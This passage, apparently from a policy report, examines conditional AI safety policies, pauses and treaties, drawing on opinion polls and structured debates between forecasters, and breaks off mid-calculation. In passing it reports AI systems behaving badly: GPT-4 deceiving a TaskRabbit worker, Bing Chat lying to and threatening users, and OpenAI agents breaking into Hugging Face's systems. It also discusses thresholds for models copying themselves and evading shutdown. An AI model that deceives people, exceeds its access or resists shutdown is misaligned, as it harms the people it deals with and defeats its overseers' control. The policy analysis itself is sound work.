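The Future of Life Institute's poll comes closest. Its options included never developing a kind of AI, developing it only after proof that it is safe and controllable, and more permissive choices. For "expert-level" AI, roughly as good as skilled human experts, 17 per cent chose never and 40 per cent chose to wait for proof. For superhuman AI, the share choosing never was higher, at 30 per cent, and the share choosing to wait for proof was slightly lower, at about 34 per cent.

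This condition requires proof of safety before lifting the prohibition, whereas Karnofsky's if-then commitments restrict a company only once there is evidence of danger. If tests are inconclusive, the prohibition would stay in force, but an if-then commitment could let the company continue.

Bryson Gillette also gave respondents background before asking about superhuman AI, including that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This background may have made people more cautious, and it makes the poll a poor guide to what people with long timelines would accept based on their own forecasts.

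No pollster appears to have asked the public to choose between safety checkpoints and a speed limit, which is the choice that matters for conditional policy. The terms come from Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Safety checkpoints are conditional policies, triggered by dangerous capabilities. A speed limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model, applies before dangerous capabilities appear. Both would appeal to someone who thinks AI is moving too fast.

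An experiment could test the idea directly. Researchers would give half the participants an early forecast and half a late one, then ask half of each group about a measure that starts today and the other half about the same measure with a capability threshold. If conditional policies work as their supporters hope, the forecast should make much more difference to support for the immediate measure. With *n* people in each of the four groups and opinion evenly split, the standard error of that comparison is about 1/√*n*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference, the researchers would need

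2.8/√*n* = 0.10, so *n* = 784,

or 3,136 people in total, about 700 more than Menon and Zhang had. A 5-point difference would take four times as many. Since a short text may not change anyone's forecast, it would probably be better to ask people for their own dates first and randomise only the measure, although other differences between people with early and late dates could then affect the result.

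Such an experiment should also include people whose objection has nothing to do with dates. In Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute complained that when OpenAI calls for regulation, it asks for rules on AGI or on models above some threshold, which excludes everything it already sells. A conditional rule would do nothing today for someone who agrees with West, however soon they expect AGI. There may be many such people. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes a study that showed more than 10,000 participants different accounts of AI. They were more concerned about job loss, bias and disinformation than about future threats to humanity, though accounts of catastrophe also raised concern. Some public support for AI regulation may therefore come from worries that a rule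 with a high capability threshold would not address.

### How much an answer about pace is worth

In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

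This figure is 15 points higher than the 49 per cent who said "too fast" in the 2023 AIMS survey, but that does not establish that concern grew over the three years, because two polls in 2023 differed by more than that on similar-sounding questions. In the other 2023 poll, conducted by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute and reported by Vox, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development down, 23 points above the AIMS figure. AIMS recorded 19 per cent as uncertain, which may account for some of the gap.

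Wording also affects how people weigh safety against competition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults in which people generally wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which voters had to choose between the two goals. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither poll specified how much of a lead the country would lose by adopting a particular safety measure, which is the main question for some opponents of a pause.

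Some people will agree with almost anything a pollster proposes. In the AIMS survey, 71 per cent supported regulation that slows AI development, but when the institute asked instead whether people opposed it, 37 per cent said they did, which brings the total to 108 per cent. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 52 per cent of people working in AI supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

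Agreeing in a poll also requires no commitment. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) tracked signatures on Change.org petitions as well as survey answers. Signing a petition is a small act, but it takes more commitment than answering a survey. Even experts may hold back when their names are attached. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that strong support for mandatory regulation in its anonymous survey has not led to broad public calls for it.

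Events may change opinions more than forecasts do. Local officials' support for regulation rose 18 points between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT made AI's abilities widely visible, although the timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* explains that the national security survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before news that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure that the incidents of that summer would have influenced the answers. Asking the same people the same questions again would show how much.

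If people do respond mainly to what AI has already done, support for safeguards should grow as systems approach a threshold, regardless of earlier forecasts. That would help keep a conditional rule in place once it starts to cost companies money. It would help much less with safeguards that take years to prepare, because those need funding before most people have seen anything to alarm them.

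## Structured exchanges between people with opposed forecasts

Between 2023 and 2025, specialists with very different expectations of AI defended their views to each other in three long exchanges, something poll respondents seldom have to do. They agreed much more easily on openness and testing than on what to do if the tests revealed something dangerous.

The two best-known forecasts appeared in April 2025. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes how AI might automate AI research and then improve very quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, perhaps reaching superintelligence. In AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to build up gradually.

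In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow because developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn how to work with them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, and say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view. They reject some readers' interpretation that they were predicting AI would stop improving. Their view complicates policies that apply only past a capability threshold, because such a threshold measures the part of the process that they think deserves less attention. They accept that AI must cross such thresholds before it can have transformative effects, but crossing them may not be enough.

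### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor helped rewrite until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

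The two camps' central agreement concerns "strong AGI", their term for AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps expect AI to be roughly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. As AI takes over one task, people will move to others, and the tasks it cannot yet do will hold back overall progress. Both also accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade, because it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

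Both sides name a capability that would change everything, as a conditional policy needs them to, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede very little by doing so. They think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it could develop. If it arrived within a decade, their theory would have failed. The two camps have therefore agreed on what would prove one of them wrong, but not on what anyone should do about it. They also specified that strong AGI would be both developed and deployed, so it is unclear whether they meant to include a system that a company uses only for its own research.

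Most of the policies they share do not depend on strong AGI at all:

| Shared policy | When it would apply |
|---|---|
| AI companies disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe | Now |
| Independent auditors evaluate systems during training and at the end of it | Now |
| Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers get stronger protection | Now |
| Governments hire people who can evaluate AI and track its progress | Now |
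| AI has no autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions | Now, though the authors of AI 2027 might relax this for systems rigorously shown to be aligned or adequately controlled |
| Governments watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors | Monitoring now, with no agreed response if they detect one |

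The first four are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. They are also much of what a conditional rule needs before its threshold is reached, so the two camps have in effect agreed to the ongoing measurement and monitoring that such a rule requires. They have not said what should happen when the threshold is reached.

The condition on critical systems resembles the options in the Future of Life Institute's poll, since in both cases evidence of safety would lift a restriction. The agreement on secret progress comes closer to a tripwire. Both camps think rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic and want information about capabilities, safety incidents and methods of control to reach the public quickly. They disagree about whether automated AI research would produce explosive progress, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow it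 down.

### Where the agreement stops

Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI might eventually arrive gradually, but too far ahead for anyone to reasonably foresee and plan for. In their guide, they compare the situation to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. AI 2027 presses them to describe 2035 or 2045, but they decline because they think writing such scenarios makes sense only to someone who already holds the other worldview.

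This creates a problem for conditional policy apart from its cost. People can agree today on safeguards for strong AGI only if they know roughly what it will be like and what will make it safe. Someone who thinks this is unknowable might accept a threshold for a near-term danger, such as advice on weapons, but reject a rule for the systems that most worry the other side.

The two camps also disagree about which safeguards would work. They agree that alignment (training AI to behave as its developers intend) is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. Narayanan and Kapoor do not find this especially alarming. Their guide describes controlling AI without alignment as possible without scientific breakthroughs, and apparently not even very hard. AI 2027 accepts this only for weaker systems and predicts that the other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.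 Both camps could endorse a rule that "strong AGI requires adequate control", but the argument would restart as soon as a company claimed to have met the requirement.

Many people have looked for a position halfway between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is difficult because each worldview is coherent, and someone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about everything at once. They also find that critics often don't address their actual arguments. For Scott Alexander, another author of AI 2027, the central question is whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss this because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does become able to improve itself. A threshold for automated AI research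 should therefore matter to them, though much less than to Alexander.

The camps also interpret the present differently. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ChatGPT's early growth shows AI is spreading unusually fast. They point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 to 200 million users, and that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on any given day. They think each side is becoming more certain as the evidence accumulates.

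Even so, they care more about agreeing on policy than on beliefs. They expect even the easy measures to be very hard to achieve in practice, and see little hope for more radical ones if the two sides cannot achieve the easy ones first.

### How the shared predictions have fared

The joint essay in Asterisk also contains predictions about the next few years, which had a mixed record by late 2026. Both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. That now looks likely. "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3", published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one that uses OpenAI's features for helping the model manage its context.

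Narayanan and Kapoor never thought high test scores would show that AI could do the corresponding job, so such scores will not settle the argument. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 also describes a gap between test scores and usefulness, but a smaller one, and it treats some tests of AI research skills as important evidence.

Both camps also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world at the start of that year would look much as it did in 2025. The AI 2027 camp agreed "only barely". At the time, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project has since moved to roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, so that camp has probably abandoned this prediction. Support for the shared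 policies has lasted better because it doesn't depend on a date for either camp.

Another prediction was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That may already be in doubt, because in October 2026 OpenAI, in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", released 722 manuscripts from an unpublished model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Whether they count as independent scientific discoveries depends on whether mathematics is a science and on how much help the model had. A further prediction, which is still open, was that neither camp would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

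The essay described continuing work on metrics that could distinguish the two futures before either arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor separately planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capability thresholds in different fields. Such metrics would have to measure what happens outside the laboratory, because two camps that draw opposite conclusions from the same test score will also disagree about whether it should trigger a safeguard.

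### Two months of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why this sort of disagreement persists by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI and included safety researchers. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned group.

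The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their forecasts for 2100. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for closer study.

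By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely changed. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics had little influence on the second change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the political response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

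The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether AI models would cross a capability threshold. It would count as crossed if METR or a similar organisation concluded by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance, and the median sceptic 1 per cent. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would influence their views. If the threshold were crossed, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

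Still, the answer would settle very little. To show how much, Rosenberg and colleagues use a typical pair of opponents, one of whom put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and the other at 22.9 per cent. Combining their forecasts gives about a 22 per cent chance that evaluators will find these abilities. If they do, the gap between the pair grows from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points, because the concerned person becomes much more worried and the sceptic hardly changes. If they do not, it shrinks to 19.2 points. The expected gap is

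0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

which is only about one point, or 5 per cent, smaller than before. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which AI does not cross the threshold and the concerned side relaxes. A conditional rule has to work in the other case, when this pair would be further apart than ever.

Events have not made this question much easier to judge. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but one break-in does not establish all three abilities.

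The groups also trusted different people. The concerned group would have been greatly reassured if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would not have changed their forecast. Sceptics paid most attention to whether superforecasters became more worried. Under a conditional rule, someone has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold, and a panel that one side chose might not persuade the other.

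They differed just as much over a pause. The median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 9 per cent if countries enforced an international pause of at least six months by 2030, and at about 22 per cent if they did not. The sceptics' figures were 0.09 and 0.10 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues caution that the figures do not measure the effect of a pause, because participants were probably also considering what else would be true in a world that agreed to one. But if sceptics expect a pause to prevent so little harm, they may reject it even after AI reaches the agreed threshold.

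People who forecast a low risk may still take it seriously. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

### A gap of four centuries

The two groups gave nearly the same probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median of 88 per cent among the concerned participants and 90 per cent among the sceptics. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said never.

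Sceptics expected such a long delay partly because many important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought that robots could take much longer to develop than AI that does only cognitive work, and that society might decide not to use the technology widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed or causing extinction, while the median concerned participant gave 4 per cent.

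Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being as well as extinction. Over the next thousand years, the groups' forecasts were surprisingly close:

| When a bad outcome occurs | Concerned group (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
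| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The periods do not add up exactly to the totals because each figure is a separate median. How much of the original gap was about timing depends on whether we compare the forecasts as ratios or in percentage points. The concerned group's final forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Its forecast for the wider set of outcomes before 2100 was less than five times theirs, so the choice of outcomes explains most of the difference in ratios. In percentage points, however, the wider set increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduced it, to 10.

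Both groups therefore see a substantial danger, but the sceptics expect most of it after 2100. This gives them a reason to want protection eventually, but much less reason to accept its burdens now. Their timeline also helps explain why a test result from 2030 would change so few minds, since it would provide little evidence about a danger that someone expects in the twenty-third century.

Participants on both sides stressed how little confidence they had in such distant forecasts. Most evidence on forecasting skill covers questions about the next two years or less, and nobody has shown that people can predict technology many decades ahead. Some answers also changed a great deal with more thought. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 37 per cent after about ten minutes considering what two deadly AI incidents of increasing size would imply, but 17 per cent after about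 an hour on a similar question. The study was small, and the researchers chose people who disagreed, so the figures describe these 22 participants better than they describe experts in general.

### What would change Cotra's and Narayanan's minds

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange from April 2025, dealt more directly with evidence and policy. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, feared that AI could become very capable before it had spent much time in the real world. Narayanan thought AI would have to learn many skills inside real organisations, which takes time and depends on people's willingness to put up with its mistakes.

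Four developments would count against this view. Narayanan suggested the laboratory test himself, while Cotra proposed the other three and he agreed that each would change his thinking:

- A developer creates a real-world ability, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to a client, mostly in a laboratory.
- A small team builds a truly reliable shopping agent, even one too slow and expensive to sell.
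- A general-purpose personal assistant that can send emails and book flights works well from the start in 2025 or 2026.
- AI companies rapidly give their own systems broad authority, such as leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

Cotra was less explicit about what would change her mind. She said that the world would be safer if AI needed huge amounts of data for each job, because harms would appear first in smaller forms and people would have many chances to respond. Evidence that training on games and simulations does not carry over to messier work should therefore reassure her. Both thought this kind of transfer was an important test, but they knew of no good way to measure it, partly because outsiders do not know what companies have trained their models on.

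Narayanan and Cotra disagreed mainly about how much warning there would be. Narayanan expected gradual change that people could track with the right measurements. He argued that without some observable sign of growing danger, the argument for costly precautions has the same structure as an argument for preparing for aliens to land tomorrow. Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so outsiders would see few useful products until very capable systems suddenly appeared. She was more concerned with where AI would first do great damage than with which job it would automate last.

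Narayanan replied that a world of companies run entirely by AI was too distant to reason about meaningfully. Cotra saw it as a problem for the next few years. This difference made it hard for them even to discuss the same policy.

Cotra and Narayanan did agree on transparency. Narayanan strongly supported Cotra's suggestion to monitor how AI companies use their own systems, because it would provide the gradual warning he wanted and be much less burdensome than restricting open models, which anyone can download and run. Cotra doubted that companies would allow such access, but METR's 2026 report on Anthropic provided some of it. The report's estimate that progress had roughly doubled supports part of Cotra's worry, but does not directly answer Narayanan's question about how much authority companies give their AI.

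### A pause that needs preparation

Cotra also tested whether Narayanan would ever accept a pause. She asked him to imagine a randomised trial showing that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox, including ordering the DNA and getting around the checks on buyers. The case resembles Karnofsky's threshold for weapons advice, but Narayanan would rather screen the materials and verify buyers' identities than pause AI, which he thought was one of the least effective ways to reduce the risk. He also hoped that regular testing would reveal the danger well before it reached this level.

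Cotra asked what should happen if it did not. Narayanan then accepted that "some version of a pause" could be warranted, provided the evidence was strong and the pause would keep the ability from attackers. The second condition could hold only if open models were well behind the most advanced ones, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

This is a real conditional agreement between people with very different expectations, but the need to act in advance undermines it. Cotra pointed out that a government that wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading in 2027 might wish it had restricted the most capable open models in 2025. Narayanan saw some value in keeping that option available, but he doubted that the benefits outweighed the downsides and thought governments would lose legitimacy if they limited people's freedom because of speculative risks. He cited the backlash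 against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he considered relatively weak. He could accept a pause after the trial, but he would not support the early restrictions that might be needed to make it work.

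## Conditional pauses, policy blueprints and treaties proposed from 2023 to 2025

In conversation, Narayanan accepted a possible pause, but this did not commit him to anything. Published proposals are slightly better evidence of what people with different forecasts will accept, because readers can sign them or refuse. The best-known proposal of 2023 was not conditional on any new capability.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. GPT-4's level of capability was a kind of threshold, but OpenAI had already reached it, so the pause would have begun immediately.

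The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter had very different expectations about AI. The Decoder lists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both fear that people could lose control of advanced AI, alongside Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to AGI. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) told readers who thought AGI was hype that this was "OK", because people could already misuse existing systems. The letter had more than 30,000 signatures by September 2023, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

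No leading company paused. Few signatories had a training run to stop, so most gave up little by signing. Elon Musk, who signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, before the six months were up. The letter is good evidence that people with different forecasts will sign the same unconditional request, but not that they would accept the sacrifices involved.

### The case for a conditional pause

In September 2023, supporters of a conditional pause argued in an online debate for regulations that would require a developer to stop improving its models once standard tests showed a set level of risk. The developer could resume when it had enough evidence that the harm would not happen. For example, the tests might measure whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help, and the pause might start when the model could do 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability.

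They thought this would be better than stopping at GPT-4. Safety researchers would have more powerful models to study when the pause began, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade governments to extend it. Companies would also accept it more easily because they would not have to give up anything they were already doing.

An unconditional pause also has a problem with enforcement. In practice it would cap the computing power used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. The supporters assumed that the cap would have to fall by half an order of magnitude a year to stay safe. If it started at 10²⁵ operations, then after *t* years it would be

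10^(25 − *t*/2),

or 10²³ after four years. Many more organisations could afford to break a cap a hundred times lower, and eventually one of them probably would.

The supporters conceded that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder for companies to game. They also took seriously two objections to any pause. Less careful developers could catch up while others waited, and unused chips and ideas could build up, making progress jump when the pause ended (an *overhang*). They thought both problems would be milder under a conditional pause, partly because they expected progress to have slowed by the time it began. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate is evidence against that assumption.

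Their most important claim for disagreements about timelines was that a conditional pause could win much wider support. They argued that most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, and that opposition falls as the condition becomes less restrictive and more obviously related to harm. They had no survey or list of backers to support this, and part of the claim is true of almost any rule, since fewer people object to a rule that restricts less.

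The same people opposed building public pressure for a pause, partly because they thought a conditional pause was too subtle a demand for a mass campaign and that the public would end up asking for an unconditional one. Most of the wider support for a conditional pause would therefore have to come from companies, researchers and officials.

### Objections from people who expect dangerous AI soon

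Some critics replied that a conditional rule covers only the risks that somebody notices. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but with current knowledge they cannot show that it is safe. These critics said that a company might still be sensible to adopt such a rule, but that the rule would leave far too much risk to be the goal of worldwide coordination.

Supporters answered that regulators could make this risk tiny by setting a very low threshold, such as an AI agent passing ten of ARC Evals' tasks. But that would also cause more of the false alarms that put off people with long timelines, making the rule less broadly appealing.

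People who agree on a capability threshold can still disagree about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts two answers. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty of their own, want developers to show that their models are safe. Ideally, a developer would prove that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, though Miotti and Wasil admit this is not yet possible. If nobody can show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, development continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

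Critics also worry that a moderate demand may hide what its supporters want. Karnofsky said openly in 2023 that he would have preferred an immediate pause. Some supporters of conditional pauses also said that a permanent worldwide ban, perhaps with one tightly controlled government project, might be better still, but they set it aside as unrealistic. Such openness answers the charge of dishonesty, but officials may still hear only the moderate request and assume that it is all the worried experts think necessary.

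International agreements also take a long time to negotiate. Talks on nuclear arms control between two countries can take three or four years once they start, and climate treaties can take a decade or more just to convene. One participant in the 2023 debate therefore wanted governments to start work immediately on a pause that would begin in two years and last until a treaty was ready. He accepted that a conditional pause might begin sooner, because he expected the remaining warning signs to appear within two years. For someone who expects advanced AI very soon, a conditional rule can be stricter than one with a fixed date, provided that governments adopt it before AI reaches the threshold.

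### Did AI already pass the thresholds?

Some people argue for applying if-then commitments retroactively. Suppose that in 2020 companies had promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, so on this argument companies should act as if they had made the promise and pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and companies have put them in place.

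Incidents that would have triggered this rule are easy to find. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute pointed out that OpenAI had documented how GPT-4, when prompted, could trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a test designed to keep out bots. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became deceptive and aggressive in 2023 and threatened its users, but notes that it could not directly harm anyone.

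Taken literally, the charge that companies ignored their thresholds is unfair. Nobody made the promise they are accused of breaking in 2020, and the people who worded it already knew what AI had gone on to do. It is also much looser than the thresholds Karnofsky proposed, which describe an ability to cause serious damage. A rule that treated GPT-4 and Bing Chat as emergencies would have confirmed the fears of people who expect false alarms. People who favour retroactive commitments reply that companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, before it definitely is. That position is reasonable, but it supports a stricter rule and does not show that anyone broke an existing one.

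A fairer test would use thresholds that people wrote down in advance, such as the suggestion to pause when an agent passed ten of ARC Evals' tasks. AI agents have improved so much since 2023 that the best ones would very probably pass today, but no government adopted the suggestion, so nobody has to respond. To learn whether anyone keeps a promise once AI reaches the threshold, we have to look at companies that made one.

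An ability may sound alarming while it is hypothetical but much less alarming once people have seen a clumsy system display it. They may then decide that the old threshold was a bad measure of danger, and sometimes they will be right. A company that wants outsiders to trust its commitment should therefore explain in advance what evidence would justify changing the threshold, so that the threshold is not changed only because people have grown used to the ability.

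### The evidence-based policy blueprint

A year after the pause debate, a different group proposed something very similar to if-then commitments. In September 2024, while California was arguing over the safety bill SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and fifteen colleagues (2024) called for a "blueprint" in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. It would match possible conditions, which could be particular model capabilities or demonstrated harms, to policy responses. They thought people might make progress on the right response even if they could not agree on how likely a condition was, which is essentially the argument for conditional policy.

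Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, noticed the resemblance. It welcomed if-then commitments as a way to bypass the debate about when AI will gain a capability. It also noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risks and opposed SB 1047. If these people had reached the same idea as METR and Karnofsky independently, that would be good evidence that the idea appeals to both sides.

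The list of authors supports this only in part. The signatories include Narayanan, who rejects attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AGI, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 the month before. But Dawn Song of Berkeley, who also signed, had already joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in recommending if-then commitments in the journal *Science*. The similarity between the two ideas may therefore not be a coincidence.

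Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the blueprint that much more powerful and risky models were likely "in the near future", and they wanted an early warning system in place as soon as possible. The paper does not give their individual forecasts, so we cannot tell how much those forecasts differed. It does show that critics and supporters of regulation for catastrophic risks could endorse the same method.

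They had not yet agreed on any of the blueprint's entries, and the disagreement could return over those. For example, a rule about cyberattacks might restrict a model once tests show that it can shut down a hospital's network, or only after someone has used AI to shut one down. Either rule would fit the blueprint, but only the one based on tests could prevent the first attack. The paper also calls for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and for research to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to existing tools such as search engines. A sceptic could accept all of this and still reject every threshold that takes effect before serious harm.

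People who agree on the responses may also disagree about who should enforce them. Transformer describes three options: companies could make voluntary promises, governments could require companies to write their own commitments and keep them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. Transformer prefers the second because competition tempts companies to break promises, and nobody yet knows enough to write detailed thresholds into law. It also warns that legislators may be too late if they wait until AI crosses a threshold and then need 24 months to pass a law.

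Casper and colleagues are more critical of the paper's four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and the blueprint itself. They consider these very easy to agree with but too vague to be useful, since nobody could tell when the authors had reached them. A database of AI risks arguably satisfied the first milestone before the paper came out.

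They also point out that the paper did not disclose five authors' ties to companies. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what these were. The ties make the paper weaker evidence that disinterested sceptics would accept costly rules, though they do not make its argument wrong.

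Casper and colleagues mainly object that waiting for evidence can prevent people from collecting it. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure before they happen. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights helped engineers neglect warnings before the disaster. They therefore want governments to require companies to document and disclose risks now, before any threshold is reached. Bommasani and colleagues would study how much transparency to require, but they also want more of it, so the two papers are closer on this point than the criticism suggests.

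The gap narrowed further in 2025. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Li helped to lead, counted predictions and models as evidence, along with harms already observed. Most of the original group also published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) in *Science*. They listed hacking with AI, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence, and suggested that expert disagreement should prompt governments to help produce more evidence.

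There is still no sign of a finished blueprint with agreed pairs of conditions and responses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evidence about hacking became much stronger, but the blueprint's endorsers had no agreed response to apply.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME, explicitly appealing to people on both sides of the timeline debate. It acknowledged that many people consider a global pause premature because AGI may still be a long way off, and quoted LeCun's comparison of today's concerns to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". But it argued that countries should have a treaty ready, because another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, might allow a developer to train AGI within months.

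The treaty would work in four steps:

1. Countries, including at least the United States and China, agree to act if AI comes too close to escaping human control.
2. Their AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, decide when this has happened.
3. Each country then halts any potentially unsafe training within its borders.
4. The countries check that the others are complying.

Existing models and narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling, would be unaffected. A company could still develop more general AI if it persuaded a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year.

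This number shows how a dispute about forecasts could become a dispute about compliance. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is about

0.12 / 77 ≈ 0.0016 per cent a year,

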